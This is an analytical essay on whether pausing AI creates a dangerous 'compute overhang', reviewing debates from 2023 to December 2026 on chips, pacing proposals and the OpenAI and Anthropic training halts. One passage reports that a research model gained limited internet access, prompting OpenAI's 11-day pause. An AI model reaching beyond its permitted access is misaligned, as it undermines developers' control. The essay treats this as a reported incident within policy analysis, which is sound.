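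Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* gives rough training costs that make such a number easier to understand: $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3, $100 million for GPT-4 and, on an extremely unreliable estimate, $2.5 billion for GPT-5. Each of the last two steps multiplies the cost by 25. Two more such steps would bring the cost of a single model to about $1.6 trillion.

In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published the day after the Journal's report, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Altman of contradicting himself. Lovely argued that if training a human-level system takes nearly all the compute the economy can supply, a shortage of chips will limit how fast anyone can improve that system afterwards. This was probably why Altman had expected a smaller overhang to mean a slower takeoff. A huge increase in chip production would loosen that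 limit and speed up AI without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of it. Lovely predicted that Altman would not get his $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely wanted Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

In the EA Forum comments on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, a reader shared two other reactions. Zvi wrote that the move invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". Scott Alexander's impression was that OpenAI cared about safety, but only as far as that was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

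Nobody in the forum discussions pointed to an answer from OpenAI. The closest thing was a remark by Altman, which Zvi quoted, that people could either work to secure the future or write Substack posts about why it would go wrong. Altman was complaining about critics, and the remark doesn't address hardware.

Some EA Forum commenters read Altman's chip plan more charitably. One thought that anyone who gives most weight to people alive today could sincerely favour faster AI, so there was no need to assume bias or bad motives. Another supposed that Altman wanted special chips for OpenAI to extend its lead and give it more control at decisive moments. A third replied that he was proposing more factories around the world, not chips for OpenAI alone, and that this would make advanced chips harder to contain. The first reading may well be right about Altman, but it defends the chip plan by dropping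 the overhang argument. A less charitable commenter suspected that he had used that argument because it seemed to fit, without a detailed model behind it.

### Whether the two positions conflict

The most sustained defence came from Logan, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, who argued that the chip plan made a slow takeoff more likely. Logan reasoned that if nearly general AI were already in wide use when the first AGI arrived, people would have taken most of the easy opportunities, leaving the AGI fewer ways to gain power suddenly. Logan extended this to technology in general, arguing that an overhang in chip factories or nanotechnology would be dangerous too, so it was safer to push everything forward.

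Another commenter answered with two thought experiments. If all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day in an extremely fast takeoff, so speeding up progress doesn't always slow takeoff. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they had left off, takeoff would be exactly as fast as before, so delay doesn't always make it faster. The effect depends on which input holds AGI back. Anyone who thinks that input is chips, as Altman apparently did in 2023, should want to relieve the chip shortage last.

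Logan conceded perhaps getting "carried away" with the idea of an overhang in everything, and would have preferred half of any $7 trillion to go to research on controllable AI. But Logan still held the original objection to a pause, that if governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade, a rogue developer could easily build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

The thought experiments suggest that Altman's consistency depends on whether algorithms or compute are the bottleneck to AGI. If algorithms are the bottleneck, new factories don't change when AGI arrives but increase the hardware that exists on that day, which contradicts his February 2023 statement outright. If compute is the bottleneck, the factories bring AGI forward, and the stock of chips when it arrives is about the same as it would have been at the later date without them. But the stock then grows faster.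 If it doubles every six months instead of every year, researchers have four times as much hardware one year after AGI, rather than twice as much.

Construction times make the conflict worse. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes two years, and that building a very large data centre with its power plant takes two to three. On the short timelines Altman preferred, much of the new supply might arrive around the time of AGI or just after it, when his argument depended on hardware being scarce.

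His best defence is that he was trying to end a shortage, so the new chips would be used rather than sit idle. A commenter who worked on AI accelerators, the chips designed for AI, compared idle chips to explosives and a steady build-up to a rocket burning its fuel. In the commenter's example, if investors ignored AI for 20 years while the cost of compute halved every two or three, $7 trillion worth of compute would fall 256-fold in price to $27 billion, and somebody would eventually use it for a sudden leap. If developers instead used each new chip at once, they would find safety problems as they went. The commenter added that accelerators suit particular kinds of network, so a very different and more dangerous design might not run on them. Others replied that building factories on this scale would still increase the number of chips flexible enough to run such a design.

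This defence works for someone who worries only about idle chips. Altman's 2023 argument was about how much hardware would exist when AGI arrived, and by that measure the two positions conflict.

Altman probably never raised the full $7 trillion, but OpenAI found other ways to get hardware. Lovely later wrote in the LessWrong thread that the post had "aged quite well", since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Altman also told people he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that he had given up direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams to concentrate on capital, supply chains and data centres.

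### How much of the hardware AI pays for

Around the end of 2024, a LessWrong user called yams asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang. Yams wrote that AI progress had greatly accelerated chip manufacture, and that an already weak argument had become almost impossible to defend. Someone who had made a similar case before added that companies were now building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres.

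The essay *against argument from overhang risk*, drafted in August 2023 and published in 2024, made that earlier case. It divides the inputs to AI progress into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes good tools and enough talented people in one place. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps also have to happen in sequence, so working through the backlog after a pause might take laboratories almost as long as doing the work without one.

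AI profits appear large enough to finance much of the chip industry's expansion, which supports the claim about demand. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of capital spending by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. TSMC's capital spending, about $150 billion over five years, covers all its factories and equipment, for every kind of customer, so it doesn't measure AI's share of advanced chip production.

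By 2026 supply still lagged demand. The head of Google's AI Studio, quoted in PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*, guessed that the gap was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap 38-fold in a year, so the guess is better evidence of how the shortage felt than of its size. That May, Newman (2026) titled a review of the state of AI *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

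The shortage can support either side. The 2024 essay treats the shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sharp jump. A commenter there, apparently the same Logan, thought it pointed the other way and worked out what a three-year pause might release. If Nvidia brought out three new generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. Logan added an equal gain from algorithms and a doubling of budgets every year:

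64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,800

The hardware figure is much too high. AI chip performance per dollar improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which gives a factor of 3.3 over three years and reduces the total to about 1,700. That is still a very large jump, but laboratories would have gained more without a pause. Training compute growing fivefold a year, multiplied by Logan's figure for algorithms, gives 5³ × 64 = 8,000 over the same three years.

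The essayist replied that chip manufacturers who had been cautious about expanding during a boom would be more cautious after losing their largest customers, and questioned whether laboratories would raise their budgets every year of a ten-year pause. Logan answered that Nvidia also sold chips for video games, that demand for running existing models would keep growing, and that physical limits on construction explained part of the shortage. A second critic thought that research spending would take a few years to fall, and that people would avoid the field only if they expected a pause to last well beyond five years.

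Suppose the computing power of the AI chips sold annually grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate since 2024. A pause would change nothing for two years, because manufacturers would finish what they had started. After that, budgets would stay flat and only price-performance would improve, at Belrose's rate of 1.32-fold a year.

| Length of pause | Growth in yearly supply if demand holds up | Growth if demand falls after two years |
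|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | 14 times |
| 10 years | about 9,500 times | 58 times |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year could hardly last a decade, so the last row exaggerates the difference. Still, falling demand greatly reduces the overhang from a long pause, though not from a short one. Belrose assumed in the twenty-year examples that chip prices would fall at a constant rate, and the demand argument gives good reason to doubt that.

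Slower growth in chip supply doesn't remove the overhang, however. In the five-year case, yearly supply is still 14 times larger when the pause ends, and no laboratory has used the increase for a larger training run. Without a pause, supply would be 98 times larger, but laboratories would have trained on the new chips as they arrived. A pause therefore leaves more unused hardware, which matters to someone who fears a jump when it ends, but less hardware in total, which matters to someone who fears that a breakthrough will suddenly make all existing hardware dangerous. The argument by yams is persuasive about the second fear but only partly answers the first.

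How much demand falls depends on what the pause covers. One commenter on the essay agreed that its reasoning applied to a thorough halt to AI research, but thought governments could realistically only limit the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Another preferred to target chip factories directly, arguing that a five-year delay in opening a large factory is harder to make up than a delay in software.

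### Who has to prove what

The essay also makes a more general argument, which a reply to the yams post, apparently by yams, singled out as the most important part. The direct effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI, and overhang is a side effect of that delay. Anyone who thinks a pause does net harm because of overhang is giving the side effect more weight than the direct effect. The essay's writer accepted that this can be right, but thought people should start by doubting it. According to the reply, anyone who raises overhang therefore has to show that it matters for the particular proposal being discussed.

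The reply also criticized pause advocates, arguing that many ask for a halt until safety catches up but don't want to examine the side effects, partly because they have no concrete plan to test. The overhang objection then seems decisive because the people raising it have numbers. According to the reply, overhang should be a final check on a pause proposal, to make sure the design doesn't set up a dangerous rebound.

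This seems a sensible way to treat the objection, though calling the effect "second-order" doesn't establish how big it is. Belrose and Stein-Perlman, who put a high value on time with powerful models, could accept the burden of proof and still argue that some pauses fail the test. Pause advocates have a similar burden, since the delay depends on governments enforcing it.

According to the essay, safety researchers would lose much time only if laboratories used up the overhang quickly after a pause, a condition that the overhang objection rarely states. If the slow takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, laboratories would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If they needed two years to build data centres and relearn how to do large runs, researchers would have as long with increasingly powerful models as they would have had without the pause. The writer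 thought laboratories were unlikely to use up the overhang within a year. However, a laboratory whose data centres are already running for other purposes could move much faster.

### A pause just before AI can do its own research

One participant in the yams thread, who did not much support the overhang argument, described a case where it might still apply. Governments might pause AI only after it had put huge numbers of people out of work. By then the systems might be close to automating AI research, or even the whole economy. If the pause left research on algorithms legal, small savings in compute could encourage more of that research, until someone could build a dangerous system without breaking the rules.

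Another participant, probably yams, set out what a person would have to believe for this to count against pausing in general:

1. Governments will most likely pause only in response to unemployment.
2. AI that causes that much unemployment is very close to automating AI research.
3. The pause lasts long enough before the big advances in algorithms for the stock of compute to grow.
4. It doesn't last long enough for safety research to make meaningful progress.

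The first participant thought the first two conditions were quite likely and was much less sure about the others. As an illustration, if the first two each had a 70% chance, the last two each had a 40% chance, and all were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 8%. But the last two conditions tend to conflict, since extra time for chips to accumulate is also extra time for safety research.

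The two disagreed most about jobs. The critic thought existing technology could automate more than 30% of work in rich countries if the economics improved a little, so mass unemployment could come long before an intelligence explosion. Something else, such as a frightening accident, might also be needed to make a pause popular. The defender thought GPT-4 was too unreliable to automate more than 1% of jobs, and that laboratories might automate their own research before ordinary workers noticed much, because progress had become hard for outsiders to see. The rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by 2026 fits the defender's view of research but makes the first condition less likely. If AI research is automated before most other work, a pause prompted by mass unemployment would come too late for this argument to matter.

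The case depends at least as much on algorithms as on hardware. A pause that also covered research on algorithms, as Holden Karnofsky had wanted, would block it if governments could enforce that pause. The critic also wasn't sure how things would go better without a pause, unless someone could train and align a protective AI in the time the pause would have lasted.

### Hardware for a million copies

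In a last reply in the thread, a commenter agreed that overhang was a bad reason to rush, because the overhang was already enormous. Developers, the commenter argued, would be able to run millions of copies of any model they trained. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) had estimated the size of this overhang in April 2024, using "overhang" in its older sense of hardware that could run many powerful systems.

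Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One such chip can generate about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second when running the model. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the training cluster can run

(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1,200,000 copies

devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for AGI. A single AGI might replace one worker and pose little risk, but a million of them could work together as a superintelligence. They would share the same weights, so any improvement to one could go to all. Specialised chips already ran a model of this size at 300 tokens per second, which would make each copy several times faster.

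Commenters on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* disputed both the number of copies and what it would mean. Some doubted that a million identical minds would coordinate better than a million people, because the copies would share the same blind spots and large groups of existing models were not much smarter than one. The most technical objection was that each running copy needs its own working memory, so a chip can run out of memory long before it runs out of computing power. One commenter assumed that AGI needs 100 trillion parameters and that each copy's working memory is 1% of the model's size. Each copy would then need about ten chips, so a million copies would need about 10 million chips, and a cluster of 24,000 chips could run only about 2,400 copies.

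A range from 2,400 to 1.2 million leaves the danger very uncertain. An AGI cluster would probably be much larger than Meta's. Another commenter noted that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises the ratio of training compute to running compute. devrandom thought the overhang would be smaller if AGI first came from many weaker models working together, which would raise the hardware cost per system, or if a new method allowed smaller training clusters.

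A pause that reduced investment in data centres would make this kind of overhang smaller. Anyone worried about it therefore has a reason to oppose building chips as fast as possible, as Altman wanted to do. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). It is an inference chip, designed to run models rather than train them, so it would mainly increase the number of copies OpenAI can run and have much less effect on the size of its next training run.

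## To December 2026: the objection in later proposals and actual pauses

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), brought "pacing" into use as a word for any deliberate control of the speed of progress, including a full stop. That autumn, two leading laboratories held back some of their own training. Overhang came up again in discussions of pacing, but several of the people who raised it were now designing slowdowns themselves and treated it as a drawback to limit.

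### Restraint without a single end

In March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, examined the broad question of slowing AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He used the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He thought it misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He preferred that developers stop at each level of capability until they met the standard for the next.

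Under such rules, everything that has built up never becomes usable all at once. Carlsmith still listed overhang among the ways restraint could do harm. His worry was that civilisation would not have adapted to the progress stored up during the restraint, whereas Nora Belrose had feared that a jump in capabilities would ruin the feedback loop of alignment research.

He thought hardware would be fairly easy to control. A few companies, such as TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, supply the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Research on algorithms worried him much more. He used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer pauses and a rogue developer with a tenth or a hundredth of its compute does not, the rogue needs this long to draw level:

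8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

Carlsmith expected algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, although AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. If the compute requirement kept halving every eight months, it would halve three times in two years. A laboratory that had obeyed the rules but kept up with the research could then get eight times as much out of its existing hardware, and this gain is the overhang from algorithms.

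Carlsmith proposed tightening the limits on compute as methods improved, as Greg Colbourn had in 2023. The proposal has the same drawback, that capabilities could jump further if the limits collapsed. But Carlsmith was counting on the limits to hold for less time. He thought a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubted that anyone could do it for decades.

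He also found a difficulty that participants in the 2023 debate had mostly passed over. David Manheim and others had answered the overhang objection by promising that regulators would let training resume in stages, as developers showed that it was safe. This is familiar work within one country, where a company gives the regulator its evidence and the regulator keeps the company's secrets. It is much harder between rival countries, because the evidence may reveal the developer's methods. If some of the inspectors came from China, the United States would assume that its algorithms were leaking, and any secret Chinese project could use them immediately. A staged ending could therefore shorten the time the restraint holds.

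Countries could avoid this by agreeing to stop, with no procedure for approving anything. Carlsmith described MIRI's proposed international agreement, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, as aimed purely at halting further progress, with the United States and China both joining willingly. He saw the appeal of such a simple plan but thought the lack of a way to approve safe development was a serious gap, partly because he didn't expect any halt to last long enough to make an approval process unnecessary.

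Some advocates want a near-proof of safety before a halt ends, but Carlsmith thought this standard could be too high because waiting has its own dangers. He put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%, and the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation holds only if people can start and stop the restraint without side effects, so anyone who expects a jump in AI capabilities when it ends also has to count the risk from that jump.

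### Bostrom's list of dangers

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book spread the idea of a hardware overhang, returned to it in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence. He listed a build-up of compute or algorithms among many ways a pause might go wrong. Like Carlsmith, he added that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

As Carlsmith summarises the paper, Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today and assumed a slowdown that works perfectly. Even then he favoured a delay of at most a few years, once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safely. He wanted to keep the delay short because people keep dying while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. His main result does not depend on overhang, which would be a further concern if the slowdown worked less well.

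One reader replied that Bostrom was describing a failed pause. The reader argued that a successful pause would prevent further progress in both compute and algorithms, make such progress taboo, and end only when the world agreed to end it. The reader answered several other items on the list in the same way, but conceded that a pause in 2023 might, in hindsight, have come too early.

The reply goes further than most pause advocates did in 2023, since it covers research as well as hardware. But it is partly true by definition, because it doesn't count a pause that ends in a jump as a success. Bostrom's list was a list of failures, so he and the reader are left disagreeing about how often pauses fail.

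### A window that a short pause can miss

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) restates the objection at more length, with the six-month pause of 2023 as its example. It argues from a "critical window", a range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones, where extra time does the most good, as Zach Stein-Perlman had also thought in 2023. A slowdown is useful if it lengthens the time the world spends in this window.

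A short pause before the window only delays the window. Overhang can then make things slightly worse, because capabilities partly catch up to their old path when the restriction ends. If the window is still far off, progress returns to its usual pace before the window begins, and the pause makes little difference. If the catch-up continues into the window, people have less time there than they would have had without a pause.

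Suppose, for illustration, that capabilities normally take 24 months to cross the window. A six-month pause ends just as the window opens, and laboratories then work at double speed until they have recovered half of the lost progress. They make the first six months' worth of progress in three months, so they cross the window in 21 months. If the pause had ended a year before the window opened, the crossing would still take 24 months.

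Suppose that regulators skip the pause and instead hold progress to half speed throughout the window. The crossing then takes 48 months, which is what the writer wants. This policy is better than the pause, but it also builds a larger overhang, because laboratories end up two years behind the path they would otherwise have followed, rather than six months behind.

The writer accepted that overhang grows during a long slowdown, and worried about it mainly because, as Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023, falling costs make the rules harder to enforce. A larger overhang also means anyone who breaks the rules gains more. Halting chip factories or academic research would stop the growth, but the writer thought this would be very damaging economically and very difficult politically.

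The article therefore recommends slowing research inside AI companies by limiting the compute available for it. A final training run uses only about a tenth as much compute as a company's research and development, so a limit on training runs alone would not restrict most of the work on algorithms. The proposal combines a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. As AI becomes more valuable, companies would be willing to pay more tax to use more compute, which would automatically release some pressure but also make the tax less and less effective as a restraint.

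On this account, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have done little harm, because laboratories would have used up the resulting overhang long before the systems of 2026 arrived. The writer objects that the pause would have gained time when extra time was of little use, and this objection holds even if nobody catches up.

### Doubts that came from elsewhere

Some people grew more wary of a pause for reasons other than overhang. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by an advocate of pausing who became more cautious after discussing the idea with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. antra argued that secret AI work, unlike a secret weapon, is useful even if nobody reveals it, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. antra also argued that regulation written in a panic would be bad and politically almost impossible to lift, and feared that a pause would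 set AI systems and humans against each other. The writer concluded that a "proactive" pause was probably neither feasible nor useful.

One of antra's points comes close to the overhang objection. Capabilities research doesn't need much compute, antra said, but few people outside the big laboratories bother with it because they expect those laboratories to get there first. A pause at the frontier would remove that discouragement, and a lot of untracked hardware already exists. antra doubted that anyone could regulate training for more than three or four years without defection. antra was predicting that progress would continue in secret, which doesn't require a jump when a pause ends. If anything, antra leaned against expecting jumps, observing that models had improved fairly gradually because every step brings new problems to solve.

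The essay still includes a hoped-for timeline, with significant slowdowns and treaties from 2028 and a "slow burn" back towards the frontier from 2035, provided that somebody works out the plan before a crisis. People who worry about overhang also ask for a slow return to the frontier.

Scott Alexander, who in 2023 had called a six-month pause counterproductive because of overhang, later wrote an imaginary debate about pausing. In it, an opponent keeps accusing a supporter of wanting America to stop alone, and the supporter keeps explaining that the proposal is for a mutual, verifiable pause with China. Their dispute is not about overhang, though some of Alexander's readers brought up hardware. One argued that China would use the time to catch up unless the pause also covered computers, chip factories and research on them. Another replied that America would keep finding uses for existing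 AI, and so would keep spending on compute and stay ahead. These readers shared the objection's first premise, that hardware improves during a pause, but they were worried about the balance between the two countries.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht drew the sharpest distinction between stopping AI and slowing it. He wrote that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looked like a blunder, whereas pacing meant choosing a speed and adjusting it. He added that nobody yet knew what pacing would involve in practice.

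### What builds up under pacing

Pacing doesn't avoid overhang either. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, made this point about a proposal from OpenAI in early December. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

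Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity falls mainly during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A limit on perplexity would therefore bar developers from pretraining models that predict text better than an agreed level.

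Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought that limiting pre-training perplexity would help but that companies could game it. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is, and subtler tricks would be harder for an auditor to spot. They also expected a significant overhang, because companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods but be unable to use them. Somebody might leak or steal those methods. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, progress could quickly return to near its original path.

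They added that almost every proposal for slowing AI has this problem, and gave two further examples: a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, and a waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model to improve its successors.

| Measure | What builds up | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining performance | Better methods that nobody has used in a large run | Breaking or relaxing the limit, or theft |
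| Cap on compute for capabilities research | Chips that are doing other work | Moving the chips back to research |
| Waiting period for new models | A stronger model that is not yet helping with research | The end of the wait |

The cap could release its overhang fastest. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If a cap held that share to 15%, a company that abandoned the cap could multiply its research compute by 64/15, or about 4.3, without buying any chips. Because the data centres would already be running, critics of the overhang objection could not argue, as they could in 2023, that a jump would have to wait for new ones. The company would have to take chips away from paying customers, which is some deterrent, though perhaps a weak one during a race.

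None of this turned Larsen and colleagues against slowing down. They wrote that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it, the same comparison as in the break-even formula for catch-up. The overhang may also never produce that faster progress, if the limits last or people lift them gradually. The group would have liked Pachocki's proposal much more if it had also limited pretraining research, so that fewer unused methods would accumulate.

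The word "overhang" had meanwhile acquired another sense. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggested that pacing might be sincerely meant but would also suit the leading laboratories by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models had caused. In this sense, slowing down shrinks an overhang, whereas Belrose had expected it to create one.

### Two laboratories hold back training

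According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic's delay was longer but covered less. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

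Amodei did not regard this as the start of a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, which did not include overhang: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

Given the trends Epoch AI reports, neither company could have accumulated much. The last row of the table uses the same rates for the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

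| Length of halt | Improvement in chips per dollar, at 49% a year | Growth in training compute, at fivefold a year | Normal rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| 6 weeks | 5% | 20% | 1.6 points |
| 6 months | 22% | 124% | 7 points |

Even full catch-up after Anthropic's delay would produce a jump less than half the size of the four-point step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. This also means neither pause can test the objection, because nobody could distinguish a jump of one or two points from the usual differences between consecutive releases.

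### Two or three days out of six weeks

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of 42 days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

At first sight, a lasting delay of 5% to 7% looks like strong support for the overhang objection, because it suggests that laboratories recover 93% to 95% of the missed progress.

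But this calculation assumes that progress stops during the pause, and in this case it didn't. Lifland described the case as delaying a pretraining run without stopping research and development. Anthropic's researchers could keep testing algorithms, improving existing models through post-training, and using those models to speed up their own work, so most of the six weeks of progress wasn't lost and there was little to make up afterward.

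The group's other estimates support this reading, because the delays get much longer when a measure slows research itself. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and said that Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effect of both waits, assuming a company applies them to every model throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated the effect of capping research compute at 15% from January 2027.

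| Measure | What it slows | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run put off by 6 weeks | A single model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Research with the newest model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Research with the newest model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 126 days until superintelligence |
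| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Research of every kind | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but a two-week wait gains several times as much as a six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and each time slows work on the next. The waits would gain more if research stopped during them, but Gould and Bostock point out that it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

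The two to three days may also reflect some real catch-up. Anthropic could start its run in January with slightly better methods than it had in November, and the published median doesn't separate that gain from work that never stopped. The difference matters to anyone who fears a jump, because capabilities stay flat and then leap if laboratories catch up after a halt, but rise throughout if the work continues by other means. Both can leave the same small delay, so the estimate is better evidence that postponing one training run achieves little than that it does any harm.

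It also leaves out other steps Anthropic took. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley pointed out that, according to Amodei's essay, the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That slows capabilities research directly, so it could easily matter more than the date of the run.

### What people objected to instead

The complaints about Anthropic's delay were mostly that it was too small or might not be real. None of the five early comments on StanislavKrym's post mentions overhang. One commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time and compute on post-training anyway, as part of a natural cycle. If so, no chips would sit idle, and the delay would build up even less overhang than the table suggests. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a pretence, someone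 inside the company would probably expose it after such a public statement.

Other critics wanted more restraint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei was offering to slow to about 85 when the driver needed to stop. Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland thought companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback deals with part of the overhang problem, since development would restart at a controlled speed, but the degree of control would depend on the size of the American lead.

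In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) described how one company could pause alone. Irving was replying to Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, which Irving said attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows its example. Stopping the small-scale research as well would limit the stock of unused methods. If rivals don't stop, the returning company only rejoins a frontier they have already advanced. The case where the plan succeeds and every company stops is harder, because they then have to agree on how to start again.

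### Where some of the earlier participants stood

Sam Altman argued in February 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would leave less of an overhang. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Altman publicly agreed within a day, along with the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind. After a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the model or models involved. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities.

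He wants something different done now, but he may not have changed his mind about anything else. He already said in his 2023 statement that developers would probably need to slow down at critical junctures, and he may think one has arrived. The remark about hardening concerns security and doesn't withdraw the claim that spare hardware makes a takeoff faster. A person could hold both views by thinking that the danger from the models now exceeds the danger from idle chips.

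In 2023 Thomas Larsen was not calling for a pause and thought one would be useful only for building lasting institutions. By December 2026 he and his co-authors considered slowing AI "extremely necessary and urgent". The plan to cap research compute reflects his earlier condition. Larsen and Dean wrote that a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Larsen now expects nearly any slowdown to create an overhang, but supports slowing down anyway.

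Zvi Mowshowitz counted overhang among the reasonable objections in 2023, but thought six months was too short for it to matter. In December 2026 he had different concerns. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States had enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But he thought that even the best safety practices Anthropic held up as an example were "woefully inadequate", and that the company was speeding up the race by trying to lead it.
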